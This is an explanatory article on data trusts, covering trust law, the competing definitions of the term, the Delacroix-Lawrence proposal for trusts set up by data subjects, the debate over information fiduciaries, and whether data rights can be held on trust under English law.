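# Data trusts: fiduciary management of personal data and its proposed use for AI training data

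## What a trust is and what a data trust is meant to do

A data trust is an arrangement in which trustees manage data, or legal rights over data, for other people, usually the people the data is about. The idea took shape in the second half of the 2010s, largely in Britain. Its supporters wanted hospitals, researchers and technology companies to be able to use personal data, on terms set by someone with a duty to look after other people's interests. Governments and companies have since used the name for a wide range of projects, some of which have no trustees. Ordinary trusts are centuries older and easier to picture, so this section explains them first.

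Suppose a mother wants her house to go to her eight-year-old son, but worries that she will die before he can look after it. She transfers the house to her sister with written instructions to rent it out, spend the rent on the boy's upbringing, and give him the house when he turns 25. The mother is the *settlor*, who puts an asset into the trust. Her sister is the *trustee*, who holds and manages it, and the boy is the *beneficiary*, for whom she manages it. The instructions are the terms of the trust. The sister appears to the tenants and in the land registry as the owner of the house. But if she moves in rent-free or keeps the rent for herself, the boy (or an adult acting for him) can go to court, which can reverse what she did, make her repay the money and replace her as trustee.

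Almost any right can go into a trust, according to *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The study gives three conditions for creating one: someone must clearly intend to create a trust, the property in it must be definite, and the beneficiaries must be identifiable, at least as a class (such as "my grandchildren"), unless the trust has a charitable purpose. Writing the word "trust" on a document does not meet any of these conditions.

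### Loyalty and care

The sister owes the boy a *fiduciary duty*. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), the UK Supreme Court described a fiduciary as someone who has undertaken to act for another in circumstances that create "an obligation of single-minded loyalty". Without the beneficiary's fully informed consent, she may not put herself where her interests conflict with his or profit from her position. She must also manage the house prudently, keep accounts and show them.

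If there are two children, the trustee has to be impartial between them, which is hard when one wants the rent paid out now and the other wants it spent on a new roof. The court accepted that one fiduciary can serve several people whose interests compete, and can even make choices that favour some over others, so long as she chooses disinterestedly. Anyone managing medical records for a hundred thousand patients will always be serving people whose interests compete.

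All this is stricter than a duty of reasonable care, which is what a driver owes to other people on the road. Reasonable care requires a person to act competently but leaves her free to pursue her own interests. Suppose the sister gets two independent valuations and buys the house herself at the full market price. She has taken reasonable care, and the boy may not have lost any money, but a court can still undo the sale because she was both seller and buyer.

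In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), the UK Supreme Court declined to soften this rule. Fiduciaries who had profited in breach of their duties argued that they should keep whatever they would have earned anyway had they behaved properly. The rule exists to deter fiduciaries from entering a conflict of interest in the first place, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *No Causation Defence for Self-Interested Fiduciaries* (2025), and allowing an argument about hypothetical profits would weaken that deterrent. If the same rule applied to data, a trustee who quietly took a fee from a company that wanted the records would have to give it up, even if the deal was good for every patient involved.

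So it matters who counts as a fiduciary, a question the UK Supreme Court considered in *Hopcraft*. Car dealers had arranged loans for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders without fully disclosing them. The customers argued that the dealers owed them a duty of loyalty. The court disagreed, because everyone in the transaction was plainly pursuing their own interests, and an offer to find the best deal is not an offer to act altruistically. One customer, whose dealer's commission came to 55% of the total charge for credit, recovered the commission, but only under a consumer-credit statute about unfair relationships. The court left the list of fiduciary relationships open. A person can become a fiduciary by consciously taking on the management of someone else's property or affairs, knowing that this carries an expectation of loyalty. But a company that offers to "look after"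 its users' data while making money from it looks much more like the car dealer than like a trustee.

### Data rights, and how little one person gets from them

In data protection law, the *data subject* is the person whom personal data is about. The *controller* is the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and is legally responsible for doing so. For example, a hospital is the controller of its patients' records, not the cloud company that stores them on its instructions. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, data subjects have the right to get a copy of their data from the controller (access), have it deleted (erasure), take it elsewhere in a reusable format (portability), and object to certain uses. All these rights have exceptions.

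Few people get much out of these rights alone. The reasons the Ada Lovelace Institute gives include long terms and conditions, slow redress, and people's tendency to take an interest only after something has gone wrong. Refusing the terms may also mean going without a service that work or school more or less requires.

Two other reasons are more fundamental. Harm often builds up from many small uses of data, each innocuous and covered by somebody's consent, so there is no single decision to contest. Data is also valuable mostly in aggregate, so a platform with ten million users loses almost nothing when one of them asks for erasure. It would have to take notice if two million asked through the same negotiator, and a data trust is supposed to create this bargaining power.

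Enthusiasts for data trusts tend to skip the Institute's caveat that better bargaining is at most a partial remedy for controllers' failure to comply with the GDPR. The regulation already obliges controllers to assess risks and build in protections before they ask anyone for consent, and part of the present trouble is that they do not.

### Three meanings of the name

In the strictest sense, a data trust is a legal trust whose property is data or, more often, data rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute uses the term this way and illustrates it with an invented school, Greenfields High, which teaches through an online platform that logs homework and test scores. Pupils and parents pool their data rights in a trust. When the school negotiates with the platform, the trustee can use the pupils' rights of access and portability as leverage over the terms. The right of portability covers a pupil's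 test answers, but the platform company may claim its software's conclusions about how that pupil learns best as intellectual property.

In this example, several schools join the trust, and the trustee sits on the board that oversees them. The trustee could easily start with the kind of conflict of interest that fiduciary law exists to prevent, which the Institute does not discuss. Schools want to keep pupils' records for years and compare results with one another, while pupils want to know how long anyone will keep their data.

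In British policy, the term "data trust" first had a much looser meaning. In 2017 the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti reviewed the country's AI industry for the government. The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) opens with a programme to develop data trusts, described as "proven and trusted frameworks and agreements". The aim was to move data from organisations that hold it to organisations that want to build AI with it. Hall and Pesenti described these trusts as a repeatable framework rather than legal entities, something like a standard set of terms and procedures that two organisations could use instead of negotiating from scratch each time. Such a framework does not require anyone to owe loyalty to the data subjects.

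Hall later acknowledged in the foreword to the Ada Lovelace Institute's study that the term now has both a figurative meaning, which was theirs, and a literal one based on trust law. O'Hara's *Data Trusts* (2019) defends something close to the figurative version, in which a data trust provides ethical, technical and governance support for trustworthy data processing. Such a trust works within existing law, so it cannot make an unlawful use of data lawful.

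The third meaning falls between these two. In *Defining a data trust* (2018), the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that works to widen access to data, called a data trust "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data". It said a data trust should have a clear purpose, trustees with fiduciary duties, some rights over the data, a set way of making decisions, an account of how people share the benefits, and lasting funding. Its list of beneficiaries includes the researchers and developers who get access to the data. A trustee would then owe loyalty both to the company that wants a set of patient records and to the patients who benefit from what the company makes with them. The law allows this, since a fiduciary with no personal stake in the outcome may choose between competing beneficiaries. But a patient who hears the word "trustee" probably expects the trustee to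 take her side.

In 2020 the Open Data Institute changed its definition of a data trust to include the words "independent, fiduciary stewardship of data". *Data trusts in 2020*, by Hardinges, explains that the old version had left the duty of loyalty implicit. The organisation did not insist on trust law because its lawyers had advised that data cannot be trust property and that other legal forms can impose fiduciary duties just as well. Other lawyers dispute how much the first point matters. Hardinges's model was the National Trust, which looks after parks and historic land in Britain and began in 1894 as a not-for-profit company.

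Hardinges also found many uses of the name that fit none of this. One American firm's "data trusts" leave each member in control of their own data, so no trustee manages it. Two Canadian companies were selling a "proprietary data trust solution" that tracks and audits data inside a business. By 2021 the term had become a policy buzzword in the EU, Britain, Canada and Australia, as Artyushina observed in *The future of data trusts and the global race to dominate AI* (2021).

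The same year, the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, also tried to define data trusts in *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021). Its definition required people who pool their data or data rights, independent trustees with fiduciary duties, and collective negotiation with data users. It then commissioned a survey of 45 people who were running such projects or working on related topics. Projects typically reported performing four or five of the six functions in the definition, but practice fell clearly short of theory on the trustee's role. This gap matters because a loyal trustee is the main thing that distinguishes a data trust from other data-sharing schemes.

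### Contracts, companies and cooperatives

More ordinary arrangements can do some of what a data trust is meant to do. A hospital can sign a contract that lets a company use its records only for cancer research and gives the hospital a right to audit. This is quicker and cheaper than setting up a trust, at least for a simple exchange. But the patients are not usually parties to the contract, so if the hospital decides not to enforce it, they generally cannot do so themselves unless the contract gives them that right. The Ada Lovelace Institute adds that an auditor has to trace what people intended through the contract's wording to what the company's systems do, which gets very hard when the harm comes from many small transactions. A person can also appoint an agent, who does owe loyalty, but the Institute objects that an agent acts for one client at a time and so lacks the collective weight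 that gives a trustee bargaining power.

A company gives an arrangement permanence, and its directors are fiduciaries. But they owe their loyalty to the company. Data subjects who are neither shareholders nor members have no claim on it, however warmly the company's website speaks of them. (A company can itself act as a trustee, and a charity can take the form of a company, so "is it a company or a trust?" is often the wrong thing to ask.)

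The members of a cooperative own and run it, each with an equal say. Driver's Seat, one of the Global Partnership on AI's case studies, is a cooperative of drivers who pool data from their work and use it to improve their performance. Members control a cooperative by voting, whereas a legal trust relies on the trustee's duty, which a court can enforce. Voting works well for people who share an interest and are willing to attend meetings. A trust may be better for someone who would rather appoint a competent person to decide for them, or who would regularly be outvoted in a cooperative. When the Ada Lovelace Institute compared the models in 2021, it could list working data cooperatives, while data trusts in the strict sense still needed pilots.

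### Six questions to ask of any data trust

Because the name settles so little, the details of each arrangement have to do the work.

- **What do the trustees hold?** It may be copies of the records, legal rights over records that stay where they are, or only a contractual power to approve and refuse requests. The Ada Lovelace Institute expects most data trusts to leave the data in place, since a central store is a large security risk for whoever runs it.
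- **Who chooses the trustees, and who can dismiss them?** Trustees who depend for their seats on the company that wants the data are independent only on paper.
- **To whom do they owe loyalty?** The answer could be the data subjects, the data users, a charitable purpose, or just the company that employs them.
- **Who can sue?** In a legal trust the beneficiaries can, and the Institute notes that the trustee then has to prove her loyalty. They have to discover the breach first, which is not easy when the transactions are complex. For a charity, a public regulator does much of the enforcing.
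- **Can people leave?** The boy in the example cannot move his house to a different aunt because he prefers her style. The Institute imagines people switching between competing data trusts fairly freely. Leaving does not by itself call back copies that a data user already has.
- **Who pays?** The money could come from the state, a sponsor, the members' subscriptions or the organisations that use the data. Fees from data users are the obvious source of steady income, and they also give the trustee a reason to say yes.

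## The 2019 proposal for trusts set up by data subjects

The best-known design for a data trust in the strict sense comes from Sylvie Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist who had suggested the idea in the *Guardian* in 2016. Their paper, *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), proposes that people pool their rights over their personal data and appoint trustees to exercise those rights for them. The trust is "bottom-up" because the data subjects choose its terms.

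Delacroix and Lawrence worry more about people gradually losing control over how others see them than about any single bad decision. A stranger with enough of a woman's shopping and browsing records may know more about her than she would tell a friend, and can keep judging her by her past even as she tries to change, a kind of harm that money does not repair very well.

A popular remedy, especially in America, is to give people ownership of their data. Delacroix and Lawrence doubt this would help. Borrowing a comparison from the lawyer Barbara Evans, they argue that owning data would be more like owning land beside a river than owning a house. Neighbours upstream and downstream have claims on the same water, and the state can restrict its use for the public good. Owners would also have to guard their data, and few people could. Van der Sloot and Keymolen (2022), in *Can we trust trust-based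 data governance models?*, put the number of organisations that process an average citizen's data at 5,000.

### Many trusts, with different terms

In this design the members are usually both settlors and beneficiaries, as if the boy in the earlier example had grown up and put his own house in trust for himself because he knew someone who would manage it better. Delacroix and Lawrence cite the land societies formed almost two centuries ago as a precedent. The right to vote then depended on owning freehold land, and people who could not afford any on their own pooled their money to buy it.

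The 2019 proposal calls for many data trusts, some publicly funded and some privately funded, so that people can choose among them and switch when their views change. One trust might give certain organisations free access to data for the public good, another might seek the highest financial return, and a third might take as few risks as possible. Some would consult their members constantly and work much like a cooperative, except that the trustees would owe fiduciary duties, while others would leave nearly all decisions to the trustees.

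This freedom has limits. Delacroix and Lawrence think the law might oblige every trust to share certain kinds of health data, and they "firmly believe" that society can require people to contribute to a greater good. Under such a law, even someone who joined the most cautious trust could have her records included in a research database.

The 2019 proposal sets four conditions for a system of data trusts. Trusts must be easy to create, so that people have enough of them to choose from. Members' data must be secure. Few people know how to build secure systems, so many trusts would probably rent storage from commercial suppliers. The data must also be portable between computer systems, and it must be possible to erase it from any of them, so that a trustee can supply it to users she approves of and withdraw it from others.

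European law meets the last two conditions only in part. The right of portability covers data that a person provided, actively or passively, and only where the controller relies on her consent or on a contract. The right of access covers all her personal data, but the controller can answer in any format, even one that is hard for software to read. Controllers have a month to answer an access request, but Delacroix and Lawrence think an efficient exchange would need an automatic answer within milliseconds. They cite research by Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten, who found that a substantial share of the organisations they queried broke the law on access. Some large organisations had never received a request, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years. Delacroix and Lawrence also concede that legislators would have to act before a member could hand these rights to a trustee.

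### One member and her loyalty card

Supermarket loyalty cards are one of the paper's case studies. Diet research depends heavily on people reporting what they eat, and their reports drift towards what they think they ought to eat. Receipts would be a useful check, but scientists have made little use of them because the terms of loyalty schemes do not normally anticipate medical research. The following example combines steps from several parts of the paper. Ruth, her trust and all the numbers are invented.

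Ruth compares several trusts and picks one with 60,000 members, whose terms allow health research and forbid advertising. She authorises the trustee to use her rights against the supermarket and does not hand over any receipts. The trustee has to make sure that the data is Ruth's to give, which is awkward because her husband uses the same card.

The trustee asks the supermarket for Ruth's purchases under the right of portability. This right covers data she provided, which probably includes her purchases but probably not the supermarket's guess that she is trying to lose weight. The trustee would have to use the right of access to see that guess.

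Suppose a team studying diet and heart disease wants two years of receipts from 10,000 people. If the team approached them directly, each person could only sign the consent form or refuse. A trustee could negotiate the terms, for example by insisting that only health professionals see the data, which is the paper's example of a safeguard. The GDPR already requires researchers to process no more personal data than they need, and one of its recitals refers to "recognised ethical standards" without defining them. Delacroix and Lawrence hope that trustees would negotiate more definite terms.

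Suppose a snack company is paying for the study and wants to keep the receipts for its marketing department. The terms forbid advertising, so the trustee has to refuse, however large the fee. The team drops the snack company, and the trustee approves the revised request. Nobody asks Ruth again, because she agreed to this kind of use when she joined. Researchers would like this feature best, but Van der Sloot and Keymolen warn that such broad consent may not satisfy the GDPR. They suggest that the trust screen out requests that do not fit a member's preferences and ask her about each one that does. This would be legally safer, but it would bring back much of the form-filling that Ruth joined a trust to avoid.

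The trustee checks that the researchers keep to the terms. Delacroix and Lawrence say a trustee is more likely to be able to do this than a patient is, which is surely true, but they say little about how. If the trustee neglects this duty, Ruth can sue, but she may recover little if the trustee has no money. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether trustees should carry liability insurance and who would pay for it, but they don't answer either question.

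A year later Ruth moves to a stricter trust and wants her receipts out of the study. The GDPR lets researchers refuse erasure when it would seriously impair their work, and losing participants halfway through can spoil a randomised sample. Her old receipts may well stay in the study while her new trustee takes charge of future ones. A careful trustee would have written deletion into the agreement with the researchers instead of relying on her legal right to erasure. The threat of erasure is weakest against medical researchers, who are among the data users the proposal is most meant to help.

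A trustee's bargaining power also depends on who she is negotiating with. A supermarket wants its customers to keep using their cards. Credit reference agencies, another of the paper's cases, are in a much stronger position, because people cannot normally get a loan without them. An agency can usually override a request for erasure, and the right of portability does not apply to it. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that a trust could use its members' right to information to make these agencies more transparent and press for better terms, which is less than they hope for elsewhere.

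### Why not make the companies loyal?

Delacroix and Lawrence insist on trustees who have no business interest in the data, whereas two earlier proposals would have put the fiduciary duty on the companies that collect it.

In 2004 the legal scholar Lilian Edwards proposed that a trust should arise by implication whenever someone shares personal data with a company, with the company as trustee. Delacroix and Lawrence credit her as the first to see that trusts suit a resource that accumulates through many small contributions. Edwards foresaw an "administrative headache", with millions of people holding claims on millions of separate trusts. Delacroix and Lawrence's more basic objection is that companies collect data for profit, while a trustee may take only a fee for her work. They also suspect that Edwards needed the trust mainly to justify a "privacy tax", which a government could levy without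 trust law.

Jack Balkin, an American constitutional lawyer, compares the companies to doctors and lawyers instead of trustees. He had already called them "information fiduciaries" in a 2014 blog post, *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age*. Because we tell doctors things that could hurt us, the law forbids doctors to use that information against us. Balkin thinks the same rule should apply to Facebook and Google. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), he assigns these companies duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty. The duties "run with the data", so a company may share data only with others who are bound in the same way.

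Delacroix and Lawrence reply that Balkin's information fiduciary resembles a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. The company would have to make as much money as possible from users' data for its shareholders while also being loyal to the users. Balkin recognised the danger of conflicts of interest, and said that the duties should not be so broad that companies could make no money from the data. Delacroix and Lawrence think he should have concluded that the two obligations are incompatible.

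Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, and the law professor David Pozen developed this objection at length. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, agree with Balkin that the big platforms do harm that calls for legal intervention, but doubt that his concept is an adequate response. Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, called the proposal "flawed—likely beyond repair". Their main points appear in Khan and Pozen's *Symposium*, a short introduction to a debate about the draft:

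- The directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders.
- Advertisers are the only customers who pay, so the company has little economic reason to put users first.
- A doctor needs to know about her patient's body in order to treat it. Facebook does not need to track people across the internet in order to connect them with their friends.
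- Surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that the company collects data to classify their interests and traits, so it is hard to say that they have accepted the terms of the relationship.

Khan and Pozen also fear that politicians would adopt the fiduciary label and then lose interest in stronger measures against the platforms' market power.

Balkin answered in 2020 that his model is "fully consistent with corporate managers' fiduciary duties to shareholders". He expects it to transform existing business models, because it is meant to give companies legal reasons to serve interests they only claim to respect. He agrees that it cannot replace competition law, but argues that competition law alone might leave some threats to privacy untouched or even worsen them. He seems to have hesitated before taking this position. According to a footnote in Khan and Pozen's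 article, he had assumed in conversation with them that directors' duties to shareholders would have to be curtailed in important respects.

In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2021), a specialist in corporate law, gives the most detailed defence of Balkin on this point. Tuch argues that Khan and Pozen confuse companies with their directors. Under Balkin's proposal, the company would owe duties to its users. Under the law of Delaware, where the relevant companies are incorporated, directors owe duties to the company and its shareholders, and must pursue the shareholders' interests within the law. If the law required Facebook to be loyal to its users, a director who made it disloyal for profit would breach her own duties. Courts also defer to directors' judgement about what is good for shareholders in the long run. Outside company takeovers, only one case is thought to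 have gone against directors for failing to maximise value, a 1919 case in which Henry Ford had more or less told the court that making money was incidental. Tuch's modern example is BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020. It is a fiduciary when it acts as their investment adviser, while its directors owe duties to its shareholders.

Tuch seems to be right about the law, and if he is, Delacroix and Lawrence overstate their case when they call the two obligations incompatible. But their argument does not depend on the legal point. BlackRock's clients pay it to make money for them, so the company and its clients want roughly the same thing much of the time. Facebook's users don't pay it. A court could still order Facebook to be loyal to them, but that duty would conflict with the company's main source of income, and users would have to detect each breach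 from outside. An independent trustee does not have that conflict unless her salary is paid by the organisations that use the data.

Tuch accepts that very strict duties would force big changes on the platforms, and thinks Khan and Pozen ought to welcome them. He also says the model should specify more clearly how far the duties reach. Richards and Hartzog (2022) offer one answer in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*. Companies would have to act in people's best interests to the extent that those people are exposed to them, and could not design products that work against those interests. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* argues, more surprisingly, that Delaware directors' existing duties already cover how a company uses data. But those duties are meant to protect the company from risk, so users benefit only when mistreating them would be risky for the company.

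Rules like Balkin's have a large advantage over data trusts because they protect people without requiring them to join anything, while a data trust does nothing for people who have never heard of it. Delacroix and Lawrence had objected that Balkin protected only people who had a contract with the company. In his 2020 version, companies also owe duties to anyone else whose data they collect.

### Low uptake and default trusts

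Delacroix and Lawrence expect the average person to have little interest in joining a data trust. Many people do not know that companies gather most of their data passively, through tracking. If only the well informed join, data trusts will give more bargaining power to the people who need it least.

Delacroix and Lawrence's mildest remedy is to make large controllers tell people that data trusts exist. A stronger one is to assign everyone who has not chosen a trust to a publicly funded default, with frequent reminders that they can move. They compare this to automatic enrolment in a pension, which is defended on the similar ground that people understand long-term risks poorly and put off acting on them. They admit that this is paternalistic and "warrants great caution". Leaving would have to stay very easy, and someone would have to keep reviewing whether the default terms suited the people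 assigned to them.

These safeguards are sensible, but a default trust differs from the one Ruth joined. A statute, rather than the members themselves, would place their rights in the hands of a trustee they did not pick, under terms somebody else wrote. This might still be good policy, but the trust would have to earn its legitimacy as other public bodies do, because its members would not have consented to it.

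### Relying on the trustee

A person who joins a data trust has to judge one trustee instead of thousands of companies. Van der Sloot and Keymolen, of Tilburg University, think an independent trust suffers much less from conflicts of interest than a platform does, but they ask how members can know whether it deserves their confidence. They suggest clear contracts, a role for members in running the trust, and certification by an outside body, though members would then have to rely on that body too.

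Delacroix and Lawrence point out that a trust cannot negotiate separately for each member. It has to group its members and strike compromises, and the result will not reflect some members' wishes. This is manageable when all the members have, for example, the same illness. It gets harder as the membership becomes larger and more varied, but the trustee needs a large membership to have bargaining power.

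Delacroix and Lawrence would answer that a dissatisfied member can switch to another trust. Switching puts some pressure on trustees, but it works best for people who read the annual report and compare the alternatives, and the proposal starts from the observation that most people do not have time for this. Delacroix and Lawrence also raise questions about other forms of oversight, including a regulator, training requirements and a code of conduct for trustees, but they do not design any of them.

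The two sides disagree more deeply about whether data trusts should lead to more use of personal data. Delacroix and Lawrence count this as a benefit, because large datasets could do a lot of good and individual consent gets in the way. Van der Sloot and Keymolen are suspicious of it, because companies will want influence over trusts that make more data available, and might seek seats on their boards or pay for advertising that steers people to the trusts friendlier to them. If a trust tries to protect its members by releasing only aggregated figures, the GDPR stops applying at some level of aggregation, and the members then lose the rights they had pooled.

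Van der Sloot and Keymolen found no direct prohibition on setting up a data trust, even under the GDPR, and this worries them. They ask whether Google or Facebook could start one, or a Russian company that invites people to deposit their political preferences before an election. They want lawmakers to decide first whether data trusts are desirable, and say they may well not be.

### Data about several people

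A good deal of personal data concerns more than one person, as Ruth's receipts include her husband. The paper's hardest case is the genome. A woman who has hers sequenced reveals a lot about her siblings, children and cousins. Police have caught murderers through DNA that distant relatives uploaded to genealogy websites. A man may also learn from his sister's DNA test that his father is not his biological father.

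Delacroix and Lawrence say that the usual rights of access, portability and erasure do not fit data of this kind. If one sister asks for erasure and the other wants a research hospital to keep the family's results, the GDPR does not give each a separate half to control. They propose a family trust, in which a person entrusts her genome for the benefit of her children or other relatives. The settlor and the beneficiaries are then different people, as with the mother and her son's house. The terms would specify whether scientists could have access, and on what conditions.

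This improves on leaving everything to whoever took the test, because the trustee owes loyalty to the relatives too. A brother could object if the trustee gave the data to an insurer. But that duty doesn't settle what the trustee should do when the brother wants nobody to see the data and his sister, who has the same disease as their mother, wants every researcher in the field to have it. Both are beneficiaries, and the trustee has to be impartial between them. Delacroix and Lawrence do not claim to have solved this problem, but they hope that trusts would give people somewhere to argue about it.

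The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen takes the difficulty much further in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021). She argues that companies collect data largely to learn how people resemble one another, so that they can use what they know about some people to make decisions about others. Suppose an insurer uses the receipts of Ruth and her fellow members to work out that people who buy certain foods cost more to insure. A man who has never joined a trust or owned a loyalty card may pay a higher premium because he told the insurer what he eats. Ruth's trustee has no duty to him, and might even have negotiated a good price for the members' data. Viljoen concludes that individual rights cannot represent everyone a dataset affects, and she favours democratic public institutions for governing data. Delacroix and Lawrence could accept much of this, since they always meant their trusts to operate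 within limits set by public law, but it would leave legislators, rather than any trustee, to protect the man.

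## Whether data or data rights can be held on trust

A trustee needs something to hold, such as the house the aunt held in the earlier example. Ruth's trustee would hold her rights against a supermarket, and in 2019 lawyers in Britain disagreed in print about whether the law allows this.

The dispute began with a 2019 report to the Open Data Institute, *Data trusts: legal and governance considerations*. Chris Reed, of Queen Mary University of London, wrote it with two law firms, BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons, after three pilot projects. Delacroix and Lawrence quote its central claim, that "data is not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense". Reed and the firms thought this was true in every legal system that has trusts. According to Out-Law, a news service that Pinsent Masons runs, the Institute then called UK trust law "inappropriate" for data trusts and recommended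 more work on corporate structures.

### Information is not property

Reed and the firms cited *Oxford v Moss* (1978), in which a student got hold of an examination paper before the exam. He had not tried to keep the paper, so the prosecution accused him of stealing the confidential information on it. The court decided that this was not theft because such information was not "intangible property" within the law of theft.

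An older case, *Boardman v Phipps* (1967), concerned a trust that owned shares in a company. A judge in the Court of Appeal had counted the shares' usefulness as a source of inside knowledge among the trust's assets. In the House of Lords, Lord Upjohn rejected this, writing that information is "normally open to all who have eyes to read and ears to hear" (quoted in Lau, Penner and Wong, *The Basics of Private and Public Data Trusts*, 2020). Two of his colleagues thought information could be trust property, but later courts have preferred Lord Upjohn's view.

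Delacroix and Lawrence point out that Reed and the firms could also have cited *Your Response v Datateam* (2014). Datateam, a magazine publisher, had outsourced its subscriber database to Your Response, which refused to release it until Datateam paid its fees. A garage can keep a car until the customer pays for the repair, and Your Response claimed the same right over the database. The Court of Appeal rejected the claim because people can control electronic information but cannot possess it. According to Out-Law, the judges admitted that the opposite ruling would have had the "beneficial effect" of bringing property law up to date with technology.

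Stephens's *Legal Rights in Data* lists further English decisions against treating information as property, the latest from 2021. Reed and the firms were right about plain information, and Lau and colleagues accept this.

### A trustee holds rights

Delacroix and Lawrence replied that this was the wrong question, because even a trustee of land, strictly speaking, holds a right to the land. When a solicitor keeps a client's money in a bank account, she holds a right to payment from the bank on trust for the client, rather than cash. One of the judges in *Your Response* had similarly said that information has never been property, but that the law does treat the rights that arise from it, such as copyright, as property.

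Delacroix and Lawrence argue that a trust does not need "property" in the ordinary sense, because a trustee can hold a right that nobody can buy or sell. Their best authority is *Don King v Warren* (2000). The boxing promoters Don King and Frank Warren had formed a partnership and agreed to share the benefit of their contracts with boxers. Warren could not assign his contracts to the partnership because they were personal to him, but the Court of Appeal held that he could still be a trustee of them for the partnership. In 2007 the same court accepted a trust over a debt that the creditor could not assign.

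Some rights are still too personal to be held on trust. Delacroix and Lawrence's example is *Caratun v Caratun* (1992), an Ontario divorce case in which the court refused to treat a husband's licence to practise dentistry as an asset that his wife could share. They say that data rights are quite different from the licence but hardly explain why. One difference is that the licence depends on the dentist's skill, whereas anyone can read data such as a list of receipts. But the right of access also depends on who the person is, since the GDPR gives it only to the data subject.

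Lau and colleagues write that courts usually distinguish personal rights from economic ones by asking what happens to them when the holder dies or goes bankrupt. A claim for damages for wrongful dismissal passes to the holder's creditors, but a statutory right to get the job back does not. By this test, data rights look rather personal. A bankrupt's right to have his browsing history deleted is of little use to his creditors, and the GDPR does not protect dead people's data. The test isn't conclusive, though, since Warren's contracts were also personal and could still be held on trust.

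The property lawyer Ben McFarlane explains in *Data Trusts and Defining Property* (2019), on the Oxford Law Blogs, that whether something counts as property depends on why the court is asking. A contractual right to receive £100, for example, is not property if the question is whether an outsider who interferes with it is automatically liable, but it is property if the question is whether a trustee can hold it. So older cases, such as the ruling that nobody can keep a database as security for a debt, do not settle whether data can be held on trust. McFarlane says a trust mainly requires the trustee to hold some specific right. He would exclude mere freedoms, such as the freedom to walk down the street, which consist only of other people having no claim against you.

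McFarlane's argument is convincing and shows that Reed and the firms drew too broad a conclusion from a correct premise, but it doesn't prove that Ruth can put her own GDPR rights into a trust.

### A trust for two companies

Reed and the firms also had practical objections. Trustees of a private trust must act for its beneficiaries, so they could not allow a socially useful project that did nothing for those people. The rule against trustees profiting from their position would also put off companies that supply data.

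Lau and colleagues call the objection about profit "clearly wrongly conceived". A trustee can also be a beneficiary, as long as she is not both the sole trustee and the sole beneficiary. In their example, a phone company, Telco, has records of where its customers go, and a transport company, Transhub, has records of how people use its trains. They set up a third company as trustee, and each signs a contract giving the trustee continuing access to its dataset. These contractual rights are the trust property. The trustee lets other companies, also owned by Telco and Transhub, analyse the combined data and build apps, and the profits go back to the two founders.

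This is a valid legal trust, but its beneficiaries are Telco and Transhub. The phone customers whose movements make up half the database cannot sue the trustee for disloyalty, because it owes them no duty of loyalty. They have only their ordinary rights under data protection law.

The example also depends on contracts that the companies write for the purpose. Lau and colleagues leave little doubt that a trustee can hold contractual rights of this kind. Ruth's rights against the supermarket come from legislation, so she needs a further argument to show that a trustee can hold them.

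### What the 2025 Act changed

English law traditionally sorted personal property into two categories. "Things in possession" are mostly physical objects, such as a gold bar. "Things in action" are rights that the holder can enforce only through the courts, such as debts and shares. A judge said in 1885 that there was no third category, which left cryptocurrency without an obvious place. The UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since December 2025, allows a thing to be property even if it belongs to neither category.

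The Act has only one substantive sentence, and it does not make anything property. The Ministry of Justice's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2024) list digital files among the things whose status is still open to argument, and leave the courts to decide. The Law Commission, the official body that proposed the reform, does not think "pure information" will ever qualify. According to Out-Law's *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions*, the Commission's main reason is that information is not "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use does not prevent another's. The Commission thought most digital files and records would fail for the same reasons.

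The first cases since the Act fit this view. In *R v Lakeman* (2026), the Court of Appeal ruled that gold pieces in the online game RuneScape are property that a person can steal. The trial judge had ruled that they were not, partly because of *Oxford v Moss*, as TechnoLlama's *If Runescape gold is property, does that mean that golden capes are also property?* recounts. The law firm Burges Salmon explains that the appeal judges distinguished the gold, which a thief can take away from a player, from pure information and from the data on the game company's servers. A hospital's patient records are much more like the data on the servers than the gold.

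In *Yuen v Li* (2026), a man accused his former wife of taking more than 2,300 bitcoin from him. *Three Months On* (Vora, 2026) reports that the judge readily treated bitcoin as property but still struck out the man's claims for wrongful interference with goods, because such claims apply only to tangible things. This supports McFarlane's point that a thing can be property for one purpose and not for another.

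The Act makes little difference to Ruth. She would have to enforce her rights against the supermarket through legal proceedings, so if they are property at all, they are things in action, a category English law recognised before the Act.

### Testing one clause

Ruth's trust asks her to sign a form saying that she settles her rights of access, erasure and portability against the supermarket. The three conditions for creating a trust apply just as they would if she were settling a house.

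The word "settle" helps to show an intention to create a trust, because it is a term trust lawyers use, but a court would also read the rest of the form. If the trustee's only duty is to carry out Ruth's orders, a court may well decide that Ruth has appointed an agent rather than a trustee. The form should state that the trustee holds the rights for the benefit of particular people, and what she must do for them.

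The clause identifies the trust's subject matter more clearly than one that settles "my data", because it names one company and three rights. "My data" could mean Ruth's receipts, the supermarket's copies of them or its guesses about her diet. All three rights have exceptions, but a trustee can hold a right that depends on a condition. Ruth could not settle her rights against shops that have never held any data about her, because those rights don't exist yet.

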